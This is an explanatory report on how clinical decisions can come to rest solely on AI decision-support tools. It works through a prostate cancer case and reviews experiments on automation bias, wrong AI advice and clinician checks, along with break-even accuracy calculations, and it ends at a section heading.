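# Keeping clinical decisions from resting solely on an AI tool

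## How an AI tool enters a clinical decision

Hospitals and doctors increasingly use software that takes in data about a patient and returns a prediction, a classification or a recommendation about their care. This software is usually called a clinical decision support system (CDSS). An early example is INTERNIST-1, a program dating from 1971 that searched for diagnoses to fit a patient's symptoms (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). Conventional programs follow rules that people wrote down. Most of the newer systems use machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to the records of past patients and the model then gives an output for a new patient. Some use a large language model (LLM), which produces text.

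Makers, hospitals and regulators generally describe such software as an auxiliary tool, meaning that its output is one input among several to a decision that a clinician makes and answers for. Sole reliance means that the decision rests on the output and nobody has exercised independent judgement. A signed order doesn't show which of these happened, because a doctor may sign it after weighing the output against everything else she knows about the patient or simply because of the output. The California committee proposed that health facilities ensure that no clinical decision rests "solely" on a CDSS, though the legal meaning of "solely" is less obvious than it may seem.

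### How common clinical AI is

The American Medical Association (AMA), the national association of US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. The best-known figure from its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) ("augmented intelligence" is the AMA's term for AI) is that 81% use AI professionally. That figure combines the 72% who named at least one use of AI in their practice with the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. The other 19% reported no use. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, compares the 81% with 38% in 2023, but the 2023 questionnaire had no answer for the unsure, so 72% against 38% is the fairer comparison. By doctors' own reports, use still nearly doubled in three years.

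Much of this use doesn't directly involve choosing a treatment. Doctors most often named summaries of medical research and standards of care (39%, up from 13% in 2024), followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%). Only 17% named assistive diagnosis, up from 12%. But a summary of the standard of care can shape what a doctor recommends, so AI probably influences the decisions of more than 17% of doctors. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, cites OpenEvidence's own estimate that 40% of US doctors use its medical question-answering tool every day.

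Hospitals report similar growth. ASTP (2025), the federal office for health information technology, found that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. ASTP's broad definition includes forecasts of missed appointments as well as treatment recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes*. Healthcare Dive puts adoption at 86% for hospitals that belong to a health system and 37% for independent ones. For generative AI in the health record, the 2024 figure was 31.5%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) reports more than 1,250 US authorizations for AI that counts as a medical device, historically about three-quarters of them in radiology.

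### One patient and one tool

Consider a man of 66 whose biopsy has shown cancer in his prostate. The cancer has not spread. His urologist assesses the risk it poses from the clinical stage, the grade of the cells under the microscope, the amount of tumor in the biopsy and the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in his blood, and places him in the "favorable intermediate-risk" group. For such a man Eastham, Auffenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically Localized Prostate Cancer*, the guideline of the American urological and radiation oncology societies, amended in 2026, tell clinicians to discuss active surveillance, radiotherapy and surgical removal of the prostate. Surveillance means regular PSA tests and repeat biopsies. (Had his cancer been low-risk, the same guideline would have made surveillance the preferred course, and there would be less to decide.)

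All three options are reasonable, and NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, finds no demonstrated difference between them in prostate cancer deaths at ten years. They differ in how they may affect his urinary, sexual and bowel function, and in what he would have to live with. *Mind the gap*, a study of how doctors judge what matters to prostate cancer patients, explains that in such preference-sensitive decisions, two people with the same condition can be better off with different choices. Suppose this man still works and dreads incontinence, but has also watched a friend die of cancer and would be troubled by leaving a tumor in place. These facts, which a biopsy slide can't show, favor different choices.

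The man is invented, but the tool in his case, ArteraAI Prostate, is real. The software estimates how dangerous a prostate cancer is from images of biopsy tissue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorized it on July 31, 2025, for men aged 55 and over who are candidates for surgery, radiotherapy or surveillance. In its order, the FDA (2025) describes it as a tool to "assist physicians", used alongside other clinical and pathological factors.

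After diagnosing the cancer, a pathologist picks the slide with the highest Gleason score, a measure of how abnormal the tissue looks. The laboratory scans the slide, checks the image for blur and defects, and uploads it. Staff may also enter clinical data, but according to the FDA's decision summary, the model does not use them. The software only copies them into the report. A urologist who sees the clinical details and the risk estimate on the same page could easily assume that the estimate already accounts for those details, and so give them no separate weight. The decision can then begin to rely on the tool before anyone has discussed treatment.

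The model then estimates the patient's ten-year risk of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer, rating each as High, Intermediate or Low. For men in the lower two metastasis categories, it also gives an individual percentage. The developers trained it on slides from earlier trials and studies in which they knew which patients had later developed metastases or died of the disease. In the main validation study, with 886 patients at three US sites, the estimated ten-year rate of metastasis was 8.1% overall, 28.1% in the High category and 3.3% in the Low category. Suppose this man's report comes back Low.

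The report goes to the pathologist before the urologist sees it. The pathologist confirms that the uploaded image contains cancer, then approves and releases the report. This check mostly concerns the image and the paperwork. The workflow does not require a separate estimate of the man's risk, and it is hard to see how anyone could verify a ten-year probability by eye. If the urologist takes the pathologist's approval as a second opinion on that probability, both doctors will be relying on the same AI output.

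The urologist then has to exercise judgement. The FDA requires labeling that tells users to use the device "in conjunction with a complete standard of care evaluation", which means considering the Low result alongside the man's PSA, any scans, his other illnesses and his life expectancy. The urologist also has to know what risk Low represents for a patient like this one. Among African American men in the validation data, the ten-year metastasis risk in the Low category was 9.0%, against 2.9% for other men, though the 9.0% figure is uncertain because the study had only 72 African American patients. A urologist with a full clinic may do none of this, and may instead read Low and then search the rest of the chart for things that agree with it.

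The urologist also has to get from a risk to a treatment, because the report doesn't name one. Artera, the company behind the tool, says in a brochure for its prostate test that the result can help determine whether surveillance may be suitable for lower-risk patients. (The brochure shows the test using clinical data as well as the slide, so it may describe a different version.) Surveillance is sensible to consider, but if she goes straight from a Low result to surveillance, both the risk estimate and the choice of treatment have come from the tool.

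The conversation with the patient should catch this. Eastham and colleagues call for shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the risks of treatment and of the cancer together with the patient's preferences. Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues (2020), in *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded*, pooled four surveys of 7,169 patients and found that 62.2% preferred to decide together with their doctor, 32.4% preferred an active role, and 5.5% wished to leave the decision to the doctor. But *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making* describes a study by Scherr and colleagues in which the doctor's recommendation influenced prostate cancer patients more than their own preferences did. That recommendation depended mainly on age and tissue findings. ArteraAI Prostate also uses tissue as input,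 so its score from the slide could determine the doctor's recommendation, and through it the patient's choice, while the patient believes he is hearing his doctor's opinion.

Finally, the urologist enters and signs an order for a schedule of PSA tests and repeat biopsies. Surveillance may well be right for this man. But if nobody mentioned surgery or radiotherapy or asked what he dreads, the plan rests on an image of his biopsy, even though his record shows a physician's decision and a patient's consent. The FDA considered the risk of wrong or misread results and gave as one reassurance that the results are "unlikely to be the only factor considered". That is plausible for a prescription tool in a field with detailed guidelines, but it is a prediction about how doctors will behave, whereas the validation study examined how well the risk categories matched patients' outcomes. The submission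 to the FDA contained no specific information on patients' perspectives.

### What different outputs leave for the clinician to do

ArteraAI Prostate produces a risk score. Other tools present their results differently, and the form of the output affects how much of the decision is left to the clinician.

An alert is the simplest way for an AI tool to enter a clinical decision. A doctor prescribes a drug, and a warning appears that it interacts with another drug the patient takes. She has to judge whether the warning matters for this patient. She also has to keep looking for problems when no warning appears. This is easier to forget, because nothing prompts her when the system misses a problem.

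After an AI tool gives a risk score, somebody still has to decide how high a risk justifies which treatment. A probability of metastasis doesn't reflect how a man would feel about incontinence from treatment.

A clinician given a ranked list of treatments needs to know what the ranking is based on. Some developers aim to rank treatments by expected results. *Utilization of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer detection*, a review, describes models that predict one patient's chance of success and risk of particular side effects under surgery and under radiotherapy. Other models predict which treatment a patient will have. To understand how men and doctors choose, *Explainable ML models for a deeper insight on treatment decision* used the records of 255,837 men with localized prostate cancer to predict whether a man would have surveillance, surgery or radiotherapy. The model was moderately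 good at this (0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and geography strongly affected its predictions of radiotherapy. If someone displayed the three probabilities in order, the list would look like advice, and radiotherapy might rank first partly because of where the patient lives.

A single-recommendation output names one diagnosis or treatment. A designer can produce it from the same model as a ranked list by hiding everything below the first line. A clinician who disagrees with the recommendation then has to supply the alternatives herself. The California committee retells a case that shows how much knowledge this may require. A hospital had models trained on data from 15,000 pneumonia patients to identify those at greatest risk, and one of the most accurate models recommended outpatient care for people with asthma. Patients with asthma had in fact died less often in the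 data, because asthma is so dangerous in pneumonia that they had automatically received more intensive care. The error was found in testing. To object, a doctor who saw only the word "outpatient" would have had to know already that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

An LLM answer can take any of these forms and add an explanation. The urologist might type in the man's details and get back two paragraphs that favor surveillance, with reasons. Checking such an answer means checking every claim, even those that sound like background knowledge, because LLMs can state false claims as confidently as true ones. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, calls these errors confabulations and argues that users easily overlook them. The model also can't account for details the urologist leaves out, such as the man's fear of incontinence. According to Chambers,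 the FDA had not authorized any device with a purely generative design by August 2026.

### Relying too much, too little, and appropriately

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than it deserves. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* quotes a definition in which users treat the output as a "heuristic replacement" for looking and thinking carefully themselves. Its example is a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who has examined a patient with chest pain and then consults the department's new AI system for a diagnosis. Heavy workload, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system all make the bias more likely. Training or design can reduce it, but on the article's reading of the research, nothing removes it reliably.

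The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following wrong advice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted mistaken computer readings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and some patients received heart drugs and blood thinners they did not need. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because no warning appears. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to alert them than when they had no decision support.

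In the case of the man with prostate cancer, a falsely reassuring result may be the hardest error to catch. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias seems to be strongest when a machine classifies a case as normal. It also describes a related problem called automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when their shift is nearly over. If the scanned slide differed in some way from those in the training data, the software could still return Low with high confidence, and a urologist who had seen it do well fifty times would have little reason to question the result.

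Distrust also has drawbacks. Under-reliance means disregarding correct advice, for instance when a doctor dismisses an accurate drug-interaction warning because so many earlier ones were useless. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts cut errors by 58.8%, and a doctor who dismisses every alert loses that benefit.

Appropriate reliance is accepting the tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The urologist would accept the Low result when the PSA and the scans are consistent with it, and reject it when a scan shows a large tumor that the biopsy needle missed. To do that, she needs some evidence about the cancer that did not come from the tool, and time to look at it. A correct result does not prove that she had either. If she followed an accurate Low result without looking at anything else, she relied solely on the tool, even though the man got sound advice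 about his risk.

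## What happens when clinicians follow wrong advice

Researchers usually study over-reliance by deliberately giving doctors some wrong advice and looking at what they do with it. Doing this with real patients would be unethical, so most of the evidence comes from short written cases (vignettes) and stored X-rays and scans. Comparing doctors who got wrong advice with doctors who got right advice measures how much their answers depend on the advice. To show that a faulty tool is worse than no tool, researchers also need answers from doctors working alone, which several of the best-known experiments lack.

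### A trial with planted errors

The experiment closest to how doctors now use chatbots took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use conventional reference sources and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive recommendations without errors and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

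Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the answers. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. On the single diagnosis that each physician put first, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%. (The registry entry, as copied by MedPath, awards 18 points for the most accurate diagnosis and 9 for a clinically reasonable alternative, so 76.1% isn't quite the share of cases that the physicians got right.)

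The two groups' main scores differ by 11.6 points, but Qazi and colleagues report an effect of 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The 14.0 is an adjusted difference, from a statistical model that estimates the effect of the flawed advice while holding other variables constant. With only 22 people in each group, such a model can easily move an estimate by a few points. Adjustment also raised the difference in first-choice diagnosis from 14.4 points to 18.3. The abstract doesn't list the variables, so it is hard to judge whether the adjusted figures are better. In both cases the plain difference lies within the confidence interval, so the choice between the two figures matters little.

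Both versions of the main result average over all six cases, including three whose recommendations contained no errors. If the physicians in the flawed group did as well as their colleagues on those three, they must have averaged about 62% on the three cases with errors, some 23 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT. The rest were unlikely to have followed recommendations they never opened, so the drop was probably larger among those who did consult it.

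The trial is small, and its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants against the 44 in the results. Six people could shift an estimate of this kind somewhat. It also had no group without AI, so it can't establish that the flawed recommendations left physicians worse off than they would have been alone. Nor was there a group without the training. Twenty hours of instruction did not prevent the errors, but it may have reduced them. (Researchers have since tested a nudge to make trained physicians more careful with such output.)

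### The same advice from a person

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of inaccurate information, not of automation. A physician might make the same errors after reading an inaccurate textbook or listening to a mistaken consultant. To demonstrate automation bias, an experimenter would have to give another group the same wrong advice and attribute it to a human.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues had earlier run a similar experiment, reported in *Do as AI say* (2021), with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a short patient history, a list of findings and a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared the advice, but some participants read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a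 deep-learning model, and the rest that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both were described as having a record on par with experts in the field.

The label made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy in either group of doctors, but the quality of the advice had a large effect. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors about 38% better. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they believed a machine had produced it, but this distrust had no visible effect on their diagnoses. A hospital whose doctors say in a survey that they are sceptical of AI therefore can't infer much about how they will act on its advice.

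Individual doctors varied widely. Among radiologists, 28% made the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% rejected the advice both times. Among the internal and emergency doctors, 42% made the wrong diagnosis both times and 17% rejected the advice both times. Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong suggestion as a correct diagnosis, even if the doctor then made a different mistake, so the actual accuracy under wrong advice may have been lower.

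This evidence suggests that Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are largely right about the cause. Doctors tend to agree with a diagnosis they are given, apparently even when it doesn't come from a computer. The experiment can't rule out a small effect of the label, particularly among the internal medicine and emergency doctors, where the difference was fairly close to statistical significance (p = 0.08). But the results in Pakistan probably had more to do with the errors in the recommendations than with their coming from a chatbot.

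This should not reassure a hospital, because software and colleagues give advice under different conditions. Doctors typically ask a colleague after they have looked at the case, Gaube and colleagues note, whereas an automated suggestion may arrive first and lead them to look for signs that confirm it. A colleague can also answer questions and admit to being unsure. A fault in a widely used program can recur in every hospital that installs it, while a mistaken colleague misleads only the few people who ask him. Giving AI advice only on request might reduce over-reliance, as Gaube and colleagues suggest, but the physicians in Pakistan had this arrangement and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

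Wrong advice did the most damage on cases that doctors already found hard. Two of the eight X-rays showed disease in places that readers often miss, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs, and on these doctors did much worse with wrong advice than with right advice. The pattern is similar in pathology. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that a deep-learning assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow its incorrect suggestions on hard cases. Doctors most want help on these cases, but they are also least able to tell when that help is wrong.

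### A biased model, with and without an explanation

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) included diagnoses made without AI. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. A patient can have more than one of these conditions, and telling them apart is difficult. The participants diagnosed two patients without AI and were right 73.0% of the time.

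The clinicians then saw six patients with AI predictions, three from a reasonably accurate standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. One of the biased models, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The standard model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%. Clinicians who got nearly three-quarters of these judgements right by themselves therefore did worse with a bad tool than with none. The trial in Pakistan could not show this, but this study could because it compared the clinicians' results with their own unaided work.

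The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians became worse at recognizing when a patient did not have a condition. Clinicians would then diagnose pneumonia in more people who don't have it, and would presumably give some of them antibiotics.

Regulators have encouraged developers to make the reasoning of AI models visible, in the hope that clinicians will notice when it is bad. Jabbour and colleagues also tested this approach. For half of the participants, each prediction came with a heatmap, a colored overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, such as those with low bone density for the model that relied on age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had considered these explanations obvious and had expected participants to see that something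 was wrong with the model.

Biased models still lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points when their predictions came with heatmaps. That was 2.3 points less than the drop without heatmaps, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have done nothing, or they may have prevented more than half of the drop. This result gives no reason to count on heatmaps as a safeguard. Jabbour says the problem is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. A doctor who sees a colored patch on an X-ray may take it as a sign that the computer has found something there.

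Explanations of an AI tool's recommendations can also make things worse. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 papers, concludes that explanations increase clinicians' trust in AI and can do so even when its recommendations are incorrect.

Other experiments, using quite different tasks, also found that accuracy depended on the quality of the advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians who used a decision support system were right 62.5% of the time when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it did not. They were somewhat more confident when using the system, but their confidence was unrelated to whether the system was right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in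 which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level, as they had for Jabbour's participants. Correct recommendations reportedly made a right decision ten times more probable, which must be an odds ratio, since accuracy that starts above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

### Whether experience protects

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether senior radiologists catch wrong advice that junior ones miss. In the study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides what happens next, from routine screening to a biopsy. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested grade from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, twelve were wrong.

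*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with 20 radiology residents in Turkey. Ten were in the first three years of training, and ten were in the last two and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. They read 15 invented cases, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote and two radiologists checked. Each case included a sentence giving an AI estimate of the risk of cancer and a short interpretation. Every case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one of them. The residents graded the lesion and chose what to do about it, so this is one of the few experiments that measure how wrong advice affects the management of a patient as well as the diagnosis.

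| Experiment and readers | Right advice | Wrong advice | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, BI-RADS grade: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, management: early residents | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.4 |

With correct advice from the AI tool, the radiologists in the German-led experiment graded mammograms almost equally well whatever their experience. With wrong advice, the most senior radiologists did clearly better than the others but still graded only 45.5% of the mammograms correctly. That figure is rough because the group had only five radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Beginners were also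 the most likely to follow the tool when it suggested too high a grade, an error that can lead to needless further tests.

The Turkish residents fit this pattern only in part. The early residents did much worse with wrong estimates, above all in the malignant cases, where the share of correct management decisions dropped from 92% to 48%. Falsely low estimates led them not to pursue lesions that the written reports described as suspicious. The advanced residents' performance hardly changed. Fourth-year residents are unlikely to be better at resisting wrong advice than radiologists with 15 years of practice, so the difference probably lies in the tasks. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, so anyone who knew the rules could see that the risk estimate didn't fit. The radiologists had to find and interpret the abnormality in the image themselves, with the suggestion in view.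 The estimates in the Turkish study were also off by a median of 41 points, and an error of that size is easier to notice than a BI-RADS grade that is slightly off.

Confidence ratings support this reading. Advanced residents' median confidence was 5 out of 5 for the sensible estimates and 1 for the wrong ones. Early residents' medians were 4 and 3. The early residents had some sense that the wrong estimates were less trustworthy, but they still followed many of them. Similarly, doctors in an experiment by Gaube and colleagues often accepted inaccurate advice while feeling less sure of the diagnosis.

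Experience helps, but how much depends on whether the doctor has an independent way to see the error. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists resisted wrong advice about X-rays better than internal medicine and emergency doctors did, yet within each group years of practice did not significantly predict who would follow it. A promise that an experienced clinician will review the output is therefore a weaker guarantee than it may sound, especially on a night shift, when the reviewer may be a second-year resident.

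### How often a tool has to be right

Wrong advice does harm and right advice helps, so whether a tool is worth having depends partly on how often it is right. Let r be the share of its advice that is right. A clinician who uses the tool can then expect to be right this often:

expected accuracy = r × (accuracy with right advice) + (1 − r) × (accuracy with wrong advice)

Jabbour and colleagues provide all the numbers for a rough calculation, if the standard model stands in for right advice and the biased models for wrong advice. Without explanations, accuracy was 75.9% with the standard model (73.0 plus 2.9) and 61.7% with the biased ones (73.0 minus 11.3). The tool stops helping at the r where expected accuracy equals the unaided 73.0%:

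75.9r + 61.7(1 − r) = 73.0

14.2r = 11.3

r ≈ 0.80

Wrong advice lowers accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, while right advice raises it by only 2.9. It therefore takes about four right predictions to make up for one wrong one, so the tool has to be right about 80% of the time before its users do any better than they would without it. A tool that is right 90% of the time would raise accuracy by 1.5 points, to 74.5%, and a perfect tool would raise it by only 2.9.

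The 80% estimate has a wide margin of error. The ends of the confidence intervals most favorable to the tool (a gain of 5.2 points and a loss of 7.2) give a break-even point of 58%, and the least favorable ends (0.5 and 15.5) give 97%. With heatmaps, the same calculation gives 67%, but relying on that figure would be unwise because the benefit of the heatmaps could be due to chance.

The standard model made some mistakes, so clinicians who received only correct predictions would probably have gained more than 2.9 points, which would lower the break-even point. The biased models may have been right about some patients by luck. If so, purely wrong advice would do more than 11.3 points of damage, which would raise the break-even point. Strictly speaking, r in this example is the share of cases in which the tool behaves like the standard model.

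The formula also assumes that clinicians react to wrong predictions in the same way however rare they are. Automation complacency makes that doubtful, because clinicians' accuracy with wrong advice may fall as r rises. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time and its users trust it so much that they get only 40% of the remaining cases right. Expected accuracy would be 74.1%, compared with 73.0% without the tool and 75.2% with the tool but no complacency, so complacency would halve the tool's benefit.

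A single r for the whole hospital can hide harm to one group of patients. Suppose a hospital uses the model that diagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80, a tenth of its patients are that old, and the tool is right for 60% of them and 95% of everyone else. If Jabbour's figures held at every age, clinicians' overall accuracy would rise from 73.0% to 74.7%, but their accuracy for patients over 80 would fall to 70.2%. The hospital would miss this drop unless it checked that group separately. The formula also counts every error equally, although a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up scan affect a patient very differently.

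Researchers can avoid some of these assumptions by recording each clinician's diagnosis before and after the advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* did this for 1,300 assessments of ear images. After seeing the AI's recommendation, clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The net gain was 338 correct diagnoses, or 26 percentage points, and the tool was evidently much better at the task than many of its users. Only 13 of the 46 new errors came from clinicians who gave way after disagreeing with the AI. In the other 33, the clinician's first diagnosis had agreed with the AI, so the clinician didn't abandon it to follow the tool. The 13 don't include clinicians who kept a wrong first diagnosis because a wrong recommendation agreed with it. Still, when the tool is strong and many clinicians find the task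 hard, following advice can do far more good than harm.

### From vignettes to patients

The experiments with planted errors used far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate. In Pakistan, half of the recommendations in the affected group contained errors, and in the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. The size of the drop in average scores therefore can't carry over to practice. The drop per wrong suggestion may carry over better, but it was also measured in an artificial situation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that readers in the mammography study believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but no deployed tool was involved.

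Some features of these experiments probably exaggerate the problem. No patient would suffer from a mistake, and the participants in Gaube's web survey worked through eight cases in about 10 to 15 minutes for a place in a raffle. They couldn't examine anyone, order another test or wait to see whether the patient improved. In a hospital, staff often discover a wrong first diagnosis when the treatment doesn't work or a second doctor takes over.

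Other features of the studies make participants perform better than they would at work. They knew they were being studied, and Gaube's participants were told to be as accurate as possible. The physicians in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes for each vignette and no other patients waiting. Half of their cases contained a planted error, so they also had a fair chance of becoming suspicious, unlike a doctor who sees one error a month. It is unclear which set of distortions is larger.

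Vignette studies fix the information that goes into the AI tool, but in practice the clinician often produces it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an ultrasound system that has built-in AI. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, because the probe's angle, the pressure and the choice of region all change the image it analyzes. The operators' biopsy recommendations were no better after they saw the AI's assessment (69.2% correct, against 69.8% before). Five patients are too few to generalize from. But if the result holds more widely, the AI's accuracy depends partly on its user, and an operator who scans poorly may get the worst advice and also be the least able to recognize it.

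*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of LLM support for diagnosis have used static text or structured tasks. Its participants instead received suggestions during a spoken consultation, while they were still asking questions and forming ideas about the cause. A wrong suggestion at that stage could influence which questions the doctor asks, and therefore which facts get recorded. Studies that use written vignettes can't capture this effect because they give participants all the facts at the start.

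There is little evidence from treated patients. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* states that researchers have found automation bias in actual practice as well as in experiments, but the clearest example, a study of computer-read electrocardiograms cited in *Black Box Warning*, concerns an older technology. Clinicians accepted a false reading in a quarter of cases. That is well below the error rates that wrong suggestions produced in mammography, perhaps because doctors have had decades to learn that these machines make mistakes. Even so, 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment, including with blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding.

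Hospitals could produce better evidence without planting errors, because the tools already make enough real ones to study. The thyroid review recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, then examining changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. Few hospitals can do this at present if the AI output is already on the screen when the doctor opens the case, because there is then no initial decision to record. Many instead assume that a person will review the output reliably, but the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that this assumption does not always hold.

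## Whether a clinician's check improves on the tool alone

Hospitals ask clinicians to review AI output partly to catch the tool's mistakes, but clinicians may also reject correct output. If the tool is more accurate than the doctors who check it, patients may be better off if the hospital acts on its output without review. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people could make better decisions by always following an AI that is more accurate than they are, which leaves little reason to involve them, ethics and law aside.

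Some tools seem to outperform doctors at particular tasks. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* pools eight studies that tested AI and clinicians on the same patients. The AI detected 88% of the cancers and the clinicians 77%. Among patients without cancer, the AI correctly ruled it out in 88% and the clinicians in 80%. The studies differed considerably and lacked formal paired tests, so the true gap could be smaller.

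Whether a check improves on such a tool depends on what the clinician does with its right and wrong answers. Let r again be the share of the tool's answers that are right. Let c be the share of its wrong answers that the clinician corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the clinician replaces with wrong ones. Then:

accuracy with the check = r(1 − w) + (1 − r)c

If the tool is right in a share r of cases, and the doctor corrects a share c of its errors but changes a share w of its right answers to wrong ones, the check improves on the tool alone only if (1 − r)c is greater than rw. When the tool is right 90% of the time, c must be more than nine times w, so a doctor who corrects 45% of the tool's errors must change fewer than 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. When the tool is right 99% of the time, c must be more than 99 times w. Even a careful doctor will therefore find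 it harder to improve on a more accurate tool.

### Counting what a check gains and loses

A recent dermatology experiment lets us calculate both rates. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then could revise their answers after seeing those of CORA, an LLM system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites passages from them. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA's own accuracy on the same questions, calculated from the published counts, was 87.5%.

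| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians ended up right in 31 of them, so c was 34%. CORA was right in 644 decisions, and the physicians ended up wrong in 67 of them, so w was 10%. With a c of 34%, they needed to keep w below 5% to break even. Decisions made by checking CORA's answers were much more accurate than those made without a tool, but about five points less accurate than CORA's own.

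Most of the loss came from under-reliance, as the physicians did not take CORA's advice in 61 of the 171 decisions in which only CORA was right. The check could still have helped, because someone who always knew whether to believe CORA or the physician would have been right in 94% of the decisions, well above what either achieved.

The physicians mostly went by the citations. When they judged that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer, they adopted its correct advice 76.9% of the time, against 34.0% when they saw no support. This was reasonable, because CORA was right more often when its citations looked supportive. But when CORA was wrong and a citation seemed to support it, the physicians kept only 8 of their 23 right answers, compared with 23 of 25 when no citation did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally. The questions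 also had a fixed set of answers and no patient, which probably favors software over doctors.

### Doctors with chatbots against chatbots alone

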